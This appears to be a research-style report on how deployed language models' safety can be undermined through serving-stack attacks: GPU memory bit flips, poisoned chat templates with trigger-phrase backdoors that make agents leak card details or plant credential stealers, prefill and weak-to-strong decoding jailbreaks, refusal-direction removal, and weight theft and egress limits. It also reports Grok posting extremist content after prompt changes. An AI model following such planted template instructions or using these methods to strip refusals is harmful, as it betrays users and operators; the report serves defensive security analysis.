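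These failures are weak evidence that HBM is safe. The GPUThor test covered one gigabyte of the A30's memory, using patterns the researchers had developed for a different type of chip. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun and Osseiran, 2023) reports bit flips in six HBM chips, though on laboratory boards that gave the researchers much more control than a program on a GPU would have. It also describes an undocumented defence in a modern chip. A GPU attack would have to get past that defence, as GPUHammer and GPUThor did with the one in GDDR6.

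Newer accelerators have error correction inside the memory chips. This can hide single flips from an attacker looking for weak bits, but three flips in one block could still defeat it. Attacks on ordinary computer memory have already beaten similar protection. Lin and colleagues warn that a triple flip would also defeat the A100's error correction, which is plausible, though an attacker would first have to produce one.

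Nvidia doesn't rule out attacks on its data-centre products. According to GPUBreach, Nvidia's earlier security notice listed several generations that may be affected, including Hopper, the H100's generation. Nvidia issued a new notice about GPUThor on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarises Nvidia's advice as turning on both ECC and the IOMMU, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each GPU. Nvidia recommends data-centre products for customers who need more assurance, and acknowledges that ECC alone is not a complete defence.

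A driver update can't fully fix the problem either. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction, or memory that counts activations more reliably, both of which would generally require new hardware. The Next Web reported that the researchers planned to release their attack code on 15 November.

### Giving each customer a whole GPU

A provider can prevent one customer from hammering another's weights by keeping them on separate GPUs. Nvidia's confidential computing mode does this by assigning whole GPUs to a single virtual machine. Another feature, Multi-Instance GPU, instead divides a card's memory so that customers don't share a bank. GPUHammer's direct tampering fails under both. It is unknown whether GPUBreach's page-table attack could work under either.

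Giving each customer a whole GPU does not protect the host, because an attacker can corrupt the page tables of their own program. If the provider separates customers only with containers, which share the host's operating system, root access could expose every other model on the machine. Virtual machines should limit the damage, since each has its own operating system and GPU driver. But JITterFlip could still be a threat if two customers' virtual machines use the same memory chips on the host.

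A laboratory that serves its own model on its own machines is much less exposed, because its customers send only prompts. An intruder would first have to run a program on those machines, perhaps by exploiting a flaw like ShadowMQ. That program would usually already have the serving engine's access to the weights, so the intruder could change them without Rowhammer. Rowhammer would matter more if the intruder had broken into a less privileged program on the same machine, such as a monitoring tool or a customer's evaluation job.

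## What can an attacker do by changing the serving software and leaving the weights alone?

An attacker with the serving engine's access could change the weights but may prefer not to, because an operator can detect the change by comparing the weights file with a clean copy. In the formula y = F(D(f_θ(T(s, x)))), the attacker can keep θ fixed and change the system prompt s, the template T, the token selection D, the filter F, or the intermediate results that the engine computes while running f_θ. How much the trained refusals still help depends on which of these the attacker changes.

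### The system prompt

Rewriting a system prompt takes no more skill than editing a text file. The effects of safety training remain in the weights, so the model will still tend to refuse a request for ransomware, even if the prompt tells it to help. When Gong and colleagues compared ways of undoing safety training, changing the prompt was less effective than fine-tuning. The prompt has more influence over behaviour that safety training leaves open, such as which subjects the model raises and what opinions it expresses.

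Two incidents in 2025 involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In one, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes Grok doing this in reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

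xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification". According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said that someone had got around its review process for prompt changes, and it promised new checks on its employees. It also promised to publish Grok's prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, SpaceDaily reports. xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out.

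On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI traced this to a code update upstream of the bot, which restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours. The update made Grok draw on X users' posts even when they were extremist, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

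Another likely cause, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025), is that xAI had updated Grok's published instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed that directive on the day of the posts. On either account, Grok's behaviour changed because of the text in its input, without any retraining.

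The May incident appears to have been an insider's change and the July one an error, but an outside intruder with the same access could have done the same. The incidents are weaker evidence about refusals, because a model has no reason to refuse a question about baseball.

### Hidden instructions in the chat template

Refusal training uses one particular chat template, so refusals depend partly on the format of the text. *ChatBug* (2024) found that prompts departing from the expected format could get unwanted answers from eight leading models. The attackers in that study were ordinary users, but someone who can edit the template can change the format for every user.

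An edited template can also add instructions. Following the notation of *BadTemplate* (2026), suppose the template normally builds the sequence

b ⊕ r ⊕ m ⊕ e

where m is a message, r marks whether it comes from the system or the user, b and e mark its beginning and end, and ⊕ joins the pieces. A poisoned template builds b ⊕ r ⊕ I ⊕ m ⊕ e instead, where I is the attacker's instruction. If r marks a system message, the model receives I as part of the operator's own instructions.

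Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, made the instruction conditional on a trigger phrase:

T′(s, x) = I ⊕ T(s, x) if the user's latest message contains the trigger
T′(s, x) = T(s, x) otherwise

Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as it did before the template was changed, so ordinary tests don't detect the change. The change took fewer than ten lines, and templates can be hundreds of lines long.

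The researchers tested 18 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. When a prompt contained the trigger "please answer precisely", the template inserted an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers, and average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. The attack worked about equally well in four inference engines, including vLLM and SGLang, because each runs the template before the model.

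Fogel and colleagues also poisoned the templates of the models behind two agents. In all four triggered trials, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In five trials with a programming agent, asking it to make an application "production ready" caused it to plant a script that stole login credentials from the application's users.

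On two larger agent benchmarks, the attack succeeded 61% and 83% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. Defences against malicious text in emails, web pages and tools did little, because the template put the instruction in the system message. One defence cut the success rate from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary task.

The model's refusal training stays intact in these attacks, since the template changes only the text the model receives. That training didn't prevent the theft of card details, but the agents used models of 20 billion parameters or fewer, and a stronger model might have recognised the instruction as criminal. A stronger model might also have followed the instruction more reliably, since Fogel and colleagues found that models better at following instructions were easier to exploit. They didn't test whether a poisoned template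 makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse. They did find that adding safety instructions to both the template and the system prompt increased refusals of known jailbreaks by an average of 12.5%, and that the models still answered every question in a harmless set.

Hugging Face's security scans passed a poisoned file that the researchers uploaded, but there is no sign yet that criminals use the method. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson examined metadata from about 156,000 model files and found no malicious templates. His review may have missed some, because he narrowed the files down to about 50 templates worth inspecting, and Fogel and colleagues later counted 3,130 different templates on the same site.

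### NemoClaw

*Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, August 2026) showed how an attacker could poison a template without persuading anyone to download a model. NemoClaw is Nvidia's tool for running the AI agent OpenClaw inside a sandbox. It can use a model served by Ollama on the developer's own machine, and its configuration left Ollama exposed. If a developer visited a malicious web page, the attacker could take control of Ollama (CVE-2026-65105).

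The researchers altered the model's template to add a hidden instruction to every system message, including the one OpenClaw sends. They had first considered putting the instruction in the model's built-in system prompt, but OpenClaw's prompt would have replaced it. The instruction remained when the user started a new conversation, because Ollama stores the template with the model. The sandbox gave little protection, because the agent could still use all the code, accounts and tools it had permission to use.

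NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* rates the flaw's severity 8.1 out of 10 and reports that no real attacks were known when the researchers disclosed it. In SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026), Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck says that NemoClaw's current design blocks the exposed setup on the configurations it covers.

### Why forcing the first words works

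A template also inserts the marker that opens the model's answer. An attacker who adds a few words after that marker can make the model continue an answer it would not otherwise have started. Researchers call this prefilling.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why it works. They compared safety-trained chat models with the base models that developers had built them from. They gave both versions a harmful request x and the first k − 1 tokens of a harmful answer y, and compared their probabilities for the next token v:

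D_k = Σ_v p_trained(v | x, y_<k) log [p_trained(v | x, y_<k) / p_base(v | x, y_<k)]

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give identical predictions. In the Llama 2 and Gemma models tested, it was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, which means safety training had mostly changed how an answer begins.

The probability of a whole harmful answer shows why this can look sufficient in ordinary tests. If h₁ is its first token and h_rest is everything after it, then

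p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h_rest | x, h₁)

Suppose training reduces the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The model then gives the harmful answer 0.09% of the time. If the attacker supplies h₁, only the second factor matters, and the probability rises to 90%.

Controlling the first words of a model's answer can also reduce harmful output. The base version of Llama 2 7B, with no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests. When the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%.

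Safety training gives a model little practice in refusing after it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't normally start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to recover from.

### Training models to recover

Qi and colleagues therefore trained Llama 2 7B on examples that supply this practice. Each contained a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r. The added loss was

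−log p_θ(r | x, h_≤k)

In half the examples k was zero, as in ordinary refusal training, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers used 256 harmful requests, along with harmless instructions to preserve the model's usual behaviour. The table shows the attack success rate for different numbers of forced tokens.

| Forced tokens | Original model | After the extra training |
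|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model's general helpfulness fell slightly, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the openings tested were the first words of straightforward harmful answers, much like those in the training examples, and an attacker can choose others.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) achieved a similar effect with a different training method. On a measure of how strongly training suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, its method averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for standard preference training. Models trained with the new method also resisted forced openings better.

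### Forced openings on newer models

Simple openings no longer work well on the best open models, but more elaborate ones do. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports tests on 50 open models, including GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Across six of the strongest, a general phrase such as "Sure, I can help you with that" succeeded on only about 20% of harmful requests, while openings that imitated internal system messages averaged 74%.

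The researchers tried 23 kinds of forced opening, with five versions of each. Nearly every model answered close to 100% of the requests in at least one of the 115 attempts. Repetition explains part of this, because DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests when asked 115 times without a forced opening. But Kimi-K2-Thinking mostly refused when asked normally, and the best single kind of opening worked on it for over 90% of the requests.

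Some reasoning models were harder to attack. When the researchers forced the opening of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, all 115 attempts combined succeeded on only 25% of requests. Leaving the reasoning empty and forcing the final answer raised that to at least 99%, but reduced the model's mathematics performance by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the opening. An opening that imitated the model's own safety analysis and concluded that the request was acceptable succeeded on 92% of requests and reduced mathematics performance by only about five points.

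Some other models wrote detailed harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these as successful attacks. That count suits an intruder on the compute node, who can read the reasoning, but it would overstate the risk for a service that hides the reasoning from users. The requests mostly called for general information, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct.

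Forcing the opening words of a model's answer may not stop the model from detecting harm internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes taking the marker that normally opens an answer and inserting it partway through. The activations at that marker separated harmful answers from harmless ones much more clearly than the activations at the answer's last token did. An operator could use this signal to stop a harmful answer midway, but an attacker who controls the serving software could switch off the check.

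### Changing the choice of tokens

The engine's sampling settings determine how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. An attacker who tries unusual settings enough times may get an answer that doesn't start with a refusal. Qi and colleagues' deeper training also helped against an attack of this kind, cutting its success rate from 54.9% to 11.3% on one set of requests.

An intruder can do much more than adjust settings. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, used two small models to steer a large one. One small model had ordinary safety training, and the other was a copy fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. At each step, the attack changes the large model's probability for a token y to

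p′(y) = (1/Z) · p_large(y) · [p_unsafe(y) / p_safe(y)]^α

All four probabilities depend on the request and the answer so far. Dividing by Z, the total over all tokens before scaling, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A larger α gives the small models more influence.

Suppose only three first tokens are possible, with these illustrative probabilities:

| Token | Large model | Small safe model | Small unsafe model | Unsafe ÷ safe | New probability, α = 1 |
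|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.058 |
| "Sure" | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.927 |
| "Well" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.015 |

Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the ratios gives 0.045, 0.72 and 0.012. These add up to Z = 0.777, and dividing by Z gives the last column. The large model's answer would have begun with "Sorry" 90% of the time, but now it begins with "Sure" 93% of the time. Raising α to 1.5 increases that to 99%.

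Because safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, the two small models tend to agree later in the answer. The ratio is then close to 1 and p′ is close to p_large, so the large model generates most of the answer from its own knowledge.

With 7-billion-parameter helpers, the attack raised the rate at which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied with harmful requests from 0.2% to 99.2%. With 1.3-billion-parameter helpers, the rate still reached 74%. Keeping the system prompt made little difference, although earlier attacks that only varied the sampling settings had failed completely with it.

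The helper models must have the same vocabulary as the large model, and the attacker needs access to the large model's token probabilities, which an intruder in the engine would have. Zhao and colleagues tested only models from around 2023. They tried to defend a model by training it away from 200 harmful answers, but this reduced the attack's success by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

### Replacing what the model remembers of the conversation

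The engine's cache stores two sets of numbers for each token it has already processed, called keys K and values V. To process a new token, each attention layer compares that token's query q with the keys and uses the result to combine the values:

output = softmax(qKᵀ/√d) V

Here d is the length of each key, and softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. In a standard model, the earlier text affects the new token only through K and V. If an attacker replaces them with keys and values from another conversation, the model continues that conversation instead.

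An attacker could put a forced opening for the model's reply in the cache while the service's logs show an ordinary request. Trained refusals would be as effective against this opening as against the same opening in plain text.

An attacker could also write keys and values that no text would produce. Ordinary safety training includes nothing like these, so there is little reason to expect the model to keep refusing when they are present. But most of them would probably produce nonsense, so the attacker would need to search for ones that produce useful answers.

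### Changing activations as the model runs

Activations offer a more reliable method, because researchers already know how to find the refusal direction r. At each point where the model adds to its residual stream h, altered software can replace h with

h′ = h − r(rᵀh)

This removes the part of h along r, just as editing the weights would. Halloran's results should therefore apply here too, including the weaker effect on reasoning models. The weights file doesn't change, so any checksum of it would still match.

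Refusals can also weaken without an attacker. Operators often approximate activations to make a model faster, for example by setting small ones to zero so that the GPU can skip part of the calculation. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 520 harmful requests. The table also gives perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

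| Activations set to zero | Attack success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 8.05 |
| 10% | 5.0% | 8.05 |
| 25% | 28.9% | 8.09 |
| 50% | 57.1% | 8.57 |
| 90% | about 0% | 206.47 |

Setting half the activations to zero nearly doubles the model's speed. An operator who checked only perplexity would see a small change and might deploy the faster version, although it answers more than half of the harmful requests. With 90% of activations set to zero, the model is too damaged to help anyone. Storing activations with fewer bits also weakened refusals. Attacks succeeded 33% to 55% of the time, and perplexity rose somewhat more than it did with half the activations set to zero.

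Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they added random errors to the activations of ten models with up to 47 billion parameters. Errors in the first few layers did most of the damage. In Llama 2 7B, the activations for harmful requests normally form a cluster separate from those for harmless requests. The errors scattered that cluster until it overlapped with the harmless one.

The researchers report that adding such errors during safety training makes refusals much more robust to approximation. This should help an operator who would otherwise weaken refusals by accident. It is a less convincing defence against an intruder, who can choose a change that targets refusals instead of adding random errors.

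### Switching off the classifier or replacing the model

An attacker who switches off the safety classifier doesn't change the model's trained refusals, so the model still refuses most plain requests. The service does lose its protection against requests that get past those refusals, including any that succeed because the attacker forced the opening words of the response or altered how tokens are selected. If the classifier runs on another machine, the attacker would have to break into that machine too.

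An attacker can also make the engine load another model under the same name, or make the gateway send requests to a different model. The NemoClaw flaw would have allowed this, because it let the attacker overwrite Ollama's models. If the operator serves a public model, a convincing replacement is easy to find, because people already publish copies with the refusal direction removed. Struppek and colleagues tested three such copies, making five attempts at each harmful request. The copy of Qwen3-Next's reasoning version answered 78% of the requests, the copy of its ordinary version answered 92%, and the copy of GPT-OSS-120B answered 98%.

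Replacing a leading closed model would be harder to hide, because an attacker who doesn't have its weights would have to use a weaker model, and users might notice worse answers. The attacker could reduce that risk by sending only some requests to the replacement.

The experiments with forced openings show that better safety training can make a model more resistant to altered text, although tailored openings still work. Such training has helped less against an attacker who controls token selection and can override the model's output at every step. If the attacker replaces the model, the original model's training offers no protection because its weights are not used to generate the answer.

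## How can weights be kept from theft and alteration in storage?

Safety training does little against someone who has a copy of the weights or can rewrite them, so security depends largely on keeping attackers away from the files. Most work on this problem concerns theft. Alteration needs separate attention because some of the best defences against theft do nothing to prevent alteration.

### RAND's five security levels

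Most discussions of weight security use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 methods that could help an attacker steal a model's weights. The methods range from exploiting software flaws and using stolen passwords to bribery, tampering with a supplier's equipment and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them.

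RAND divided attackers into five classes by skill and resources. With the experts' help, it then estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. Eight methods were probably feasible only for the top two classes, which are mainly state-backed groups, so a company that thinks only about criminals could easily overlook them. Each security level describes the protection needed against one class and includes the measures from the levels below.

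| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a dedicated system, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people |
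| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output, isolated storage, confidential computing when available |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers |

RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because the best attackers will know ways through some defences that nobody else has discovered. If eight layers each stopped half of attacks and failed independently, only one attack in 256 would get through them all. But a corrupt administrator might be able to open several layers at once.

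The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The lower levels are therefore a fairly reliable guide to good practice, but the upper ones are closer to informed guesses.

### The SL5 Standard

In 2024, RAND said that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from leading laboratories, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of the requirements. The draft assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

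The draft begins with whatever takes longest to prepare. The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the buildings, chips and vetted staff already exist. Chip makers need years to add a security feature, so a laboratory has to request one long before needing it.

Systems that handle protected models would have to be in Red Zones, areas that meet US government standards for rooms holding sensitive intelligence. These have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, and shielding that keeps electronic signals from leaking out. Interlocking doors stop anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. The network inside has no outside connection. Within this network, the machines that work directly with the weights form smaller Weight Enclaves, each in a single building and with a physical limit on outgoing data.

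The AI chips in an enclave would store their own keys, block the host computer from reading protected memory, encrypt the data they send each other and run only signed code. They would also have to resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current commercial chips fall short of this.

Staff would have one of five clearance levels, each with stricter vetting and monitoring than the one below. Only people at the highest level could enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

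### Fewer copies and fewer people

Each extra copy of the weights gives a thief another target. From SL2 upwards, RAND recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The weights exposed in the Fireworks breach were unfinished versions, so working copies need protection too. But a popular service needs many copies, because each group of GPUs running the model needs its own.

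Encryption at rest makes stored weights unreadable without the key. If the company keeps the key in a separate system, the weights stay protected even when a thief steals a disk or a password that opens only the storage. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that the European standards body ETSI includes encryption of stored models in its framework.

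The server still has to decrypt the weights to run the model, since computing with encrypted numbers is far too slow for large models. An intruder who gets onto the server through a flaw like ShadowMQ can then read the weights in memory. Confidential computing, which encrypts memory while a program is using it, is meant to prevent this.

Someone who is allowed to use the key can also misuse it. From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends that sensitive actions require more than one person's approval, and the SL5 draft suggests enforcing this by splitting the key. A simple way is to choose a random string A, as long as the key K, and calculate

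B = K ⊕ A

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If K is 1011 and A is 0110, then B is 1101. One person keeps A and the other keeps B. Either string alone is consistent with every possible key, but together they give A ⊕ B = K.

Requiring two people to approve decryption prevents one dishonest or deceived employee from decrypting the stored weights. It doesn't help if both people are dishonest, or if an intruder reaches a server that has already decrypted the weights. A large service reloads its weights too often for two people to approve each time, so the requirement is more practical for exporting or changing the weights than for everyday use.

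Most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights file. They can send requests to a program that runs the model and returns only the results. RAND recommends that, from SL3 upward, even authorised people use the weights only through such a program, which should be simple enough to check thoroughly. The SL5 draft also bans interactive programming inside Weight Enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might combine several individually harmless operations to leak data, and that current systems cannot prevent this.

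Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Narrow interfaces reduce the disagreement because they let many people use a model without being able to copy it. They also protect against alteration if they don't let users change the weights.

### Limiting how much data can leave

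Model weights are much larger than most secrets. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) therefore proposed an egress limit, a strict cap on how much data can leave a company's servers. With this cap, even an attacker who completely controls the servers may be unable to get the weights out in a useful amount of time.

Sending a file of M bits over a connection that carries C bits per second takes M/C seconds. A model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each takes up 8 × 10¹² bits, or one terabyte. Sending it out takes 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) at 1 gigabit per second and 8 million seconds (about 93 days) at 1 megabit per second.

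A limit on outgoing data has to leave room for customers' answers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A single limit just high enough for all that text, roughly 93 megabits per second, would therefore let a thief copy the weights out in about a day. Doing so would displace every customer's answer, which someone would notice. Using a tenth of the capacity would take ten days but attract less attention.

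### Compression, extra channels and patience

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. A thief can compress a model much more than its operators can, because operators need the compressed model to run quickly, while a thief can repair the damage later with further training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* by dividing the weights into small blocks and replacing each with an entry from a short list of typical blocks.

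The table shows how long it would take to exfiltrate a trillion weights at 1 megabit per second if they could be compressed as much as the smaller models in the experiments. The scores are from MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%.

| Bits per weight | Time to leave | Result in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 93 days | No further compression |
| 3 | 35 days | 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5% to 65.5% |
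| 1.5 | 17 days | Same model fell to 48.5% |
| 1.15 | 13 days | 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 56.5% to 54.9% |
| 0.1 | 28 hours | No repaired model tested |

The larger model may have done worse because it received only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the smaller one. Even a billion tokens was only about 0.01% of the smaller model's original training data. The evidence for compression to 0.1 bits per weight is much weaker. Brown and colleagues measured how closely the compressed weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 matched the originals, but did not check whether the compressed model still worked. It is therefore reasonable to worry about compression to about one bit per weight, but a theft in 28 hours is speculation.

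An intruder can also save time by using several channels. If ten data centres each hold a copy and each allow 1 megabit per second, an intruder in all of them can take a tenth of the weights from each. The theft then takes about nine days instead of 93, or little more than one day if the weights are compressed to 1.15 bits each. An egress limit must therefore cover the combined traffic on all routes, including the model's own answers, in which a thief can hide pieces of the weights. It cannot stop an employee from carrying out a disk, which is why the higher security levels also require guards, searches and bans on personal devices.

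A patient thief may simply wait. If the defender has a probability p of detecting the theft each day, the thief remains undetected for T days with probability

(1 − p)^T

With a 5% chance of detection each day, a 93-day theft succeeds less than 1% of the time, but a 13-day theft succeeds about half the time. Brown and colleagues assumed a daily chance of only 0.1%, which would let even the 93-day theft succeed 91% of the time. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent groups last for years before anyone discovers them. A low limit makes the theft take longer, but the company also has to look for intruders during that time.

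Operators could try to frustrate a slow thief by regularly rearranging the weights. An attention layer uses two matrices, W_Q and W_K, to compare tokens, and the result depends on the product W_Qᵀ W_K. For any invertible matrix O, the operator can replace W_Q with (O⁻¹)ᵀW_Q and W_K with OW_K. The product then becomes

W_Qᵀ O⁻¹ O W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

Stored weights can be changed so that the model behaves exactly as before, but pieces copied before and after the change no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could partly undo this by converting each piece to a standard form and retraining. They recovered one layer with little effort, but recovering a whole model was much harder.

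Defenders can use compression too, because smaller answers permit a lower limit on outgoing data. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed chatbot text to about a tenth of the space its tokens normally take. They also tested a method in which a small model writes the answer and the large model sends only ten bits, which are its yes-or-no replies to ten questions about that answer.

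On the harder tests, this let the small model solve 7% to 38% of the problems it had got wrong but a stronger model could solve. Much of the gain came from the small model reconsidering its work, since it usually did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. The large model could also see the correct answers when it replied. Customers would probably lose most of the benefit of the stronger model.

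RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate users. The calculations suggest that the limits work best for a model that produces little output, such as one used only by a laboratory's own researchers.

If a theft succeeds, a watermark in the weights may help investigators trace it. Brown and colleagues used one layer to hide a 128-bit record of when and where a copy was stored, and they could still read the record after ordinary fine-tuning. They didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

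### Detecting altered files

A model's size protects it much less against alteration than against theft. PrisonBreak changed at most 25 bits. Deleting the refusal direction changes many weights, but the attacker needs to bring in only the direction. In a model whose residual stream has 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, the direction is about 131,000 bits, which takes 0.13 seconds to send at 1 megabit per second. An egress limit doesn't restrict incoming data, and RAND's report covers only theft.

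Operators can use a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, to detect whether the file has been altered. Changing even one bit gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to create another file with the same hash. But if the correct hash is stored beside the file, an intruder may be able to replace both.

A digital signature solves this problem. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone with write access to a company's Hugging Face account could replace a model file but could not sign the new version without the private key. The check is useful only if the operator gets the public key from a trustworthy source and refuses to load files that fail it.

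A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since someone signed it with that key, but not that the model was safe when it was signed. If an attacker had already poisoned the training data or planted a backdoor in the weights, the developer would unknowingly sign the compromised model. The signature covers only the files the developer included, so a poisoned chat template could go unnoticed if the developer signed only the weights. An older version with weaker refusals would still have a valid signature, so operators also need to check the version.

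The check also applies only to the file, usually when the server loads it. PrisonBreak changes the copy in GPU memory afterwards. An intruder who controls the server can do the same, or skip the check.

Policy proposals have begun to cover alteration as well as theft. In a proposed regulatory framework from June, Anthropic (2026) counts both theft and malicious modification of a model's weights as critical safety incidents. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends response plans for theft and for tampering with checkpoints, the saved versions of a model. The SL5 draft includes integrity among its goals.

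### What the laboratories promise

In May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and preliminary limits on outgoing data. These controls were mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them.

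The same policy recommends stronger security across the industry, roughly equal to RAND's SL4, once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this unconditionally on its own. For models that automate research, it plans ambitious security research, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that it had begun two such projects by April 2026.

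The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that if this is what safety requires, anything less is insufficient by Anthropic's own standard. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains why the company changed its promise, though these reasons don't make the weights harder to steal. A careful company that stopped on its own to meet the requirements might lose the lead to less careful ones, and the earlier policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold that triggered burdensome requirements.

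In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), RAND's lead author Nevo judged the other two leading laboratories' commitments weak. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo wrote that OpenAI promised no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Google has since published its 2026 framework, and OpenAI lists security controls in its documentation for Astra, so Nevo's judgement may be out of date.

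Promises also don't show how secure the laboratories are. In May 2025, Thiergart, who works closely with their security teams, informally estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps working on parts of SL4 and some well behind.

Outsiders have no agreed test for checking how well a company protects its weights. The July agenda of a workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards agency, included talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a government framework for AI data centres. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that a common standard would let companies show customers and insurers how secure they are. Anthropic withholds some details of its protections to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but makes independent assessment more important.

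### Can SL5 protect a model in daily use?

The case against SL5 is that a popular model is in the memory of many servers, which depend on large numbers of engineers and suppliers. A state needs only one way in, and strong software security doesn't make up for an employee who takes bribes. In 2024, RAND considered it infeasible to use standard products and methods to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

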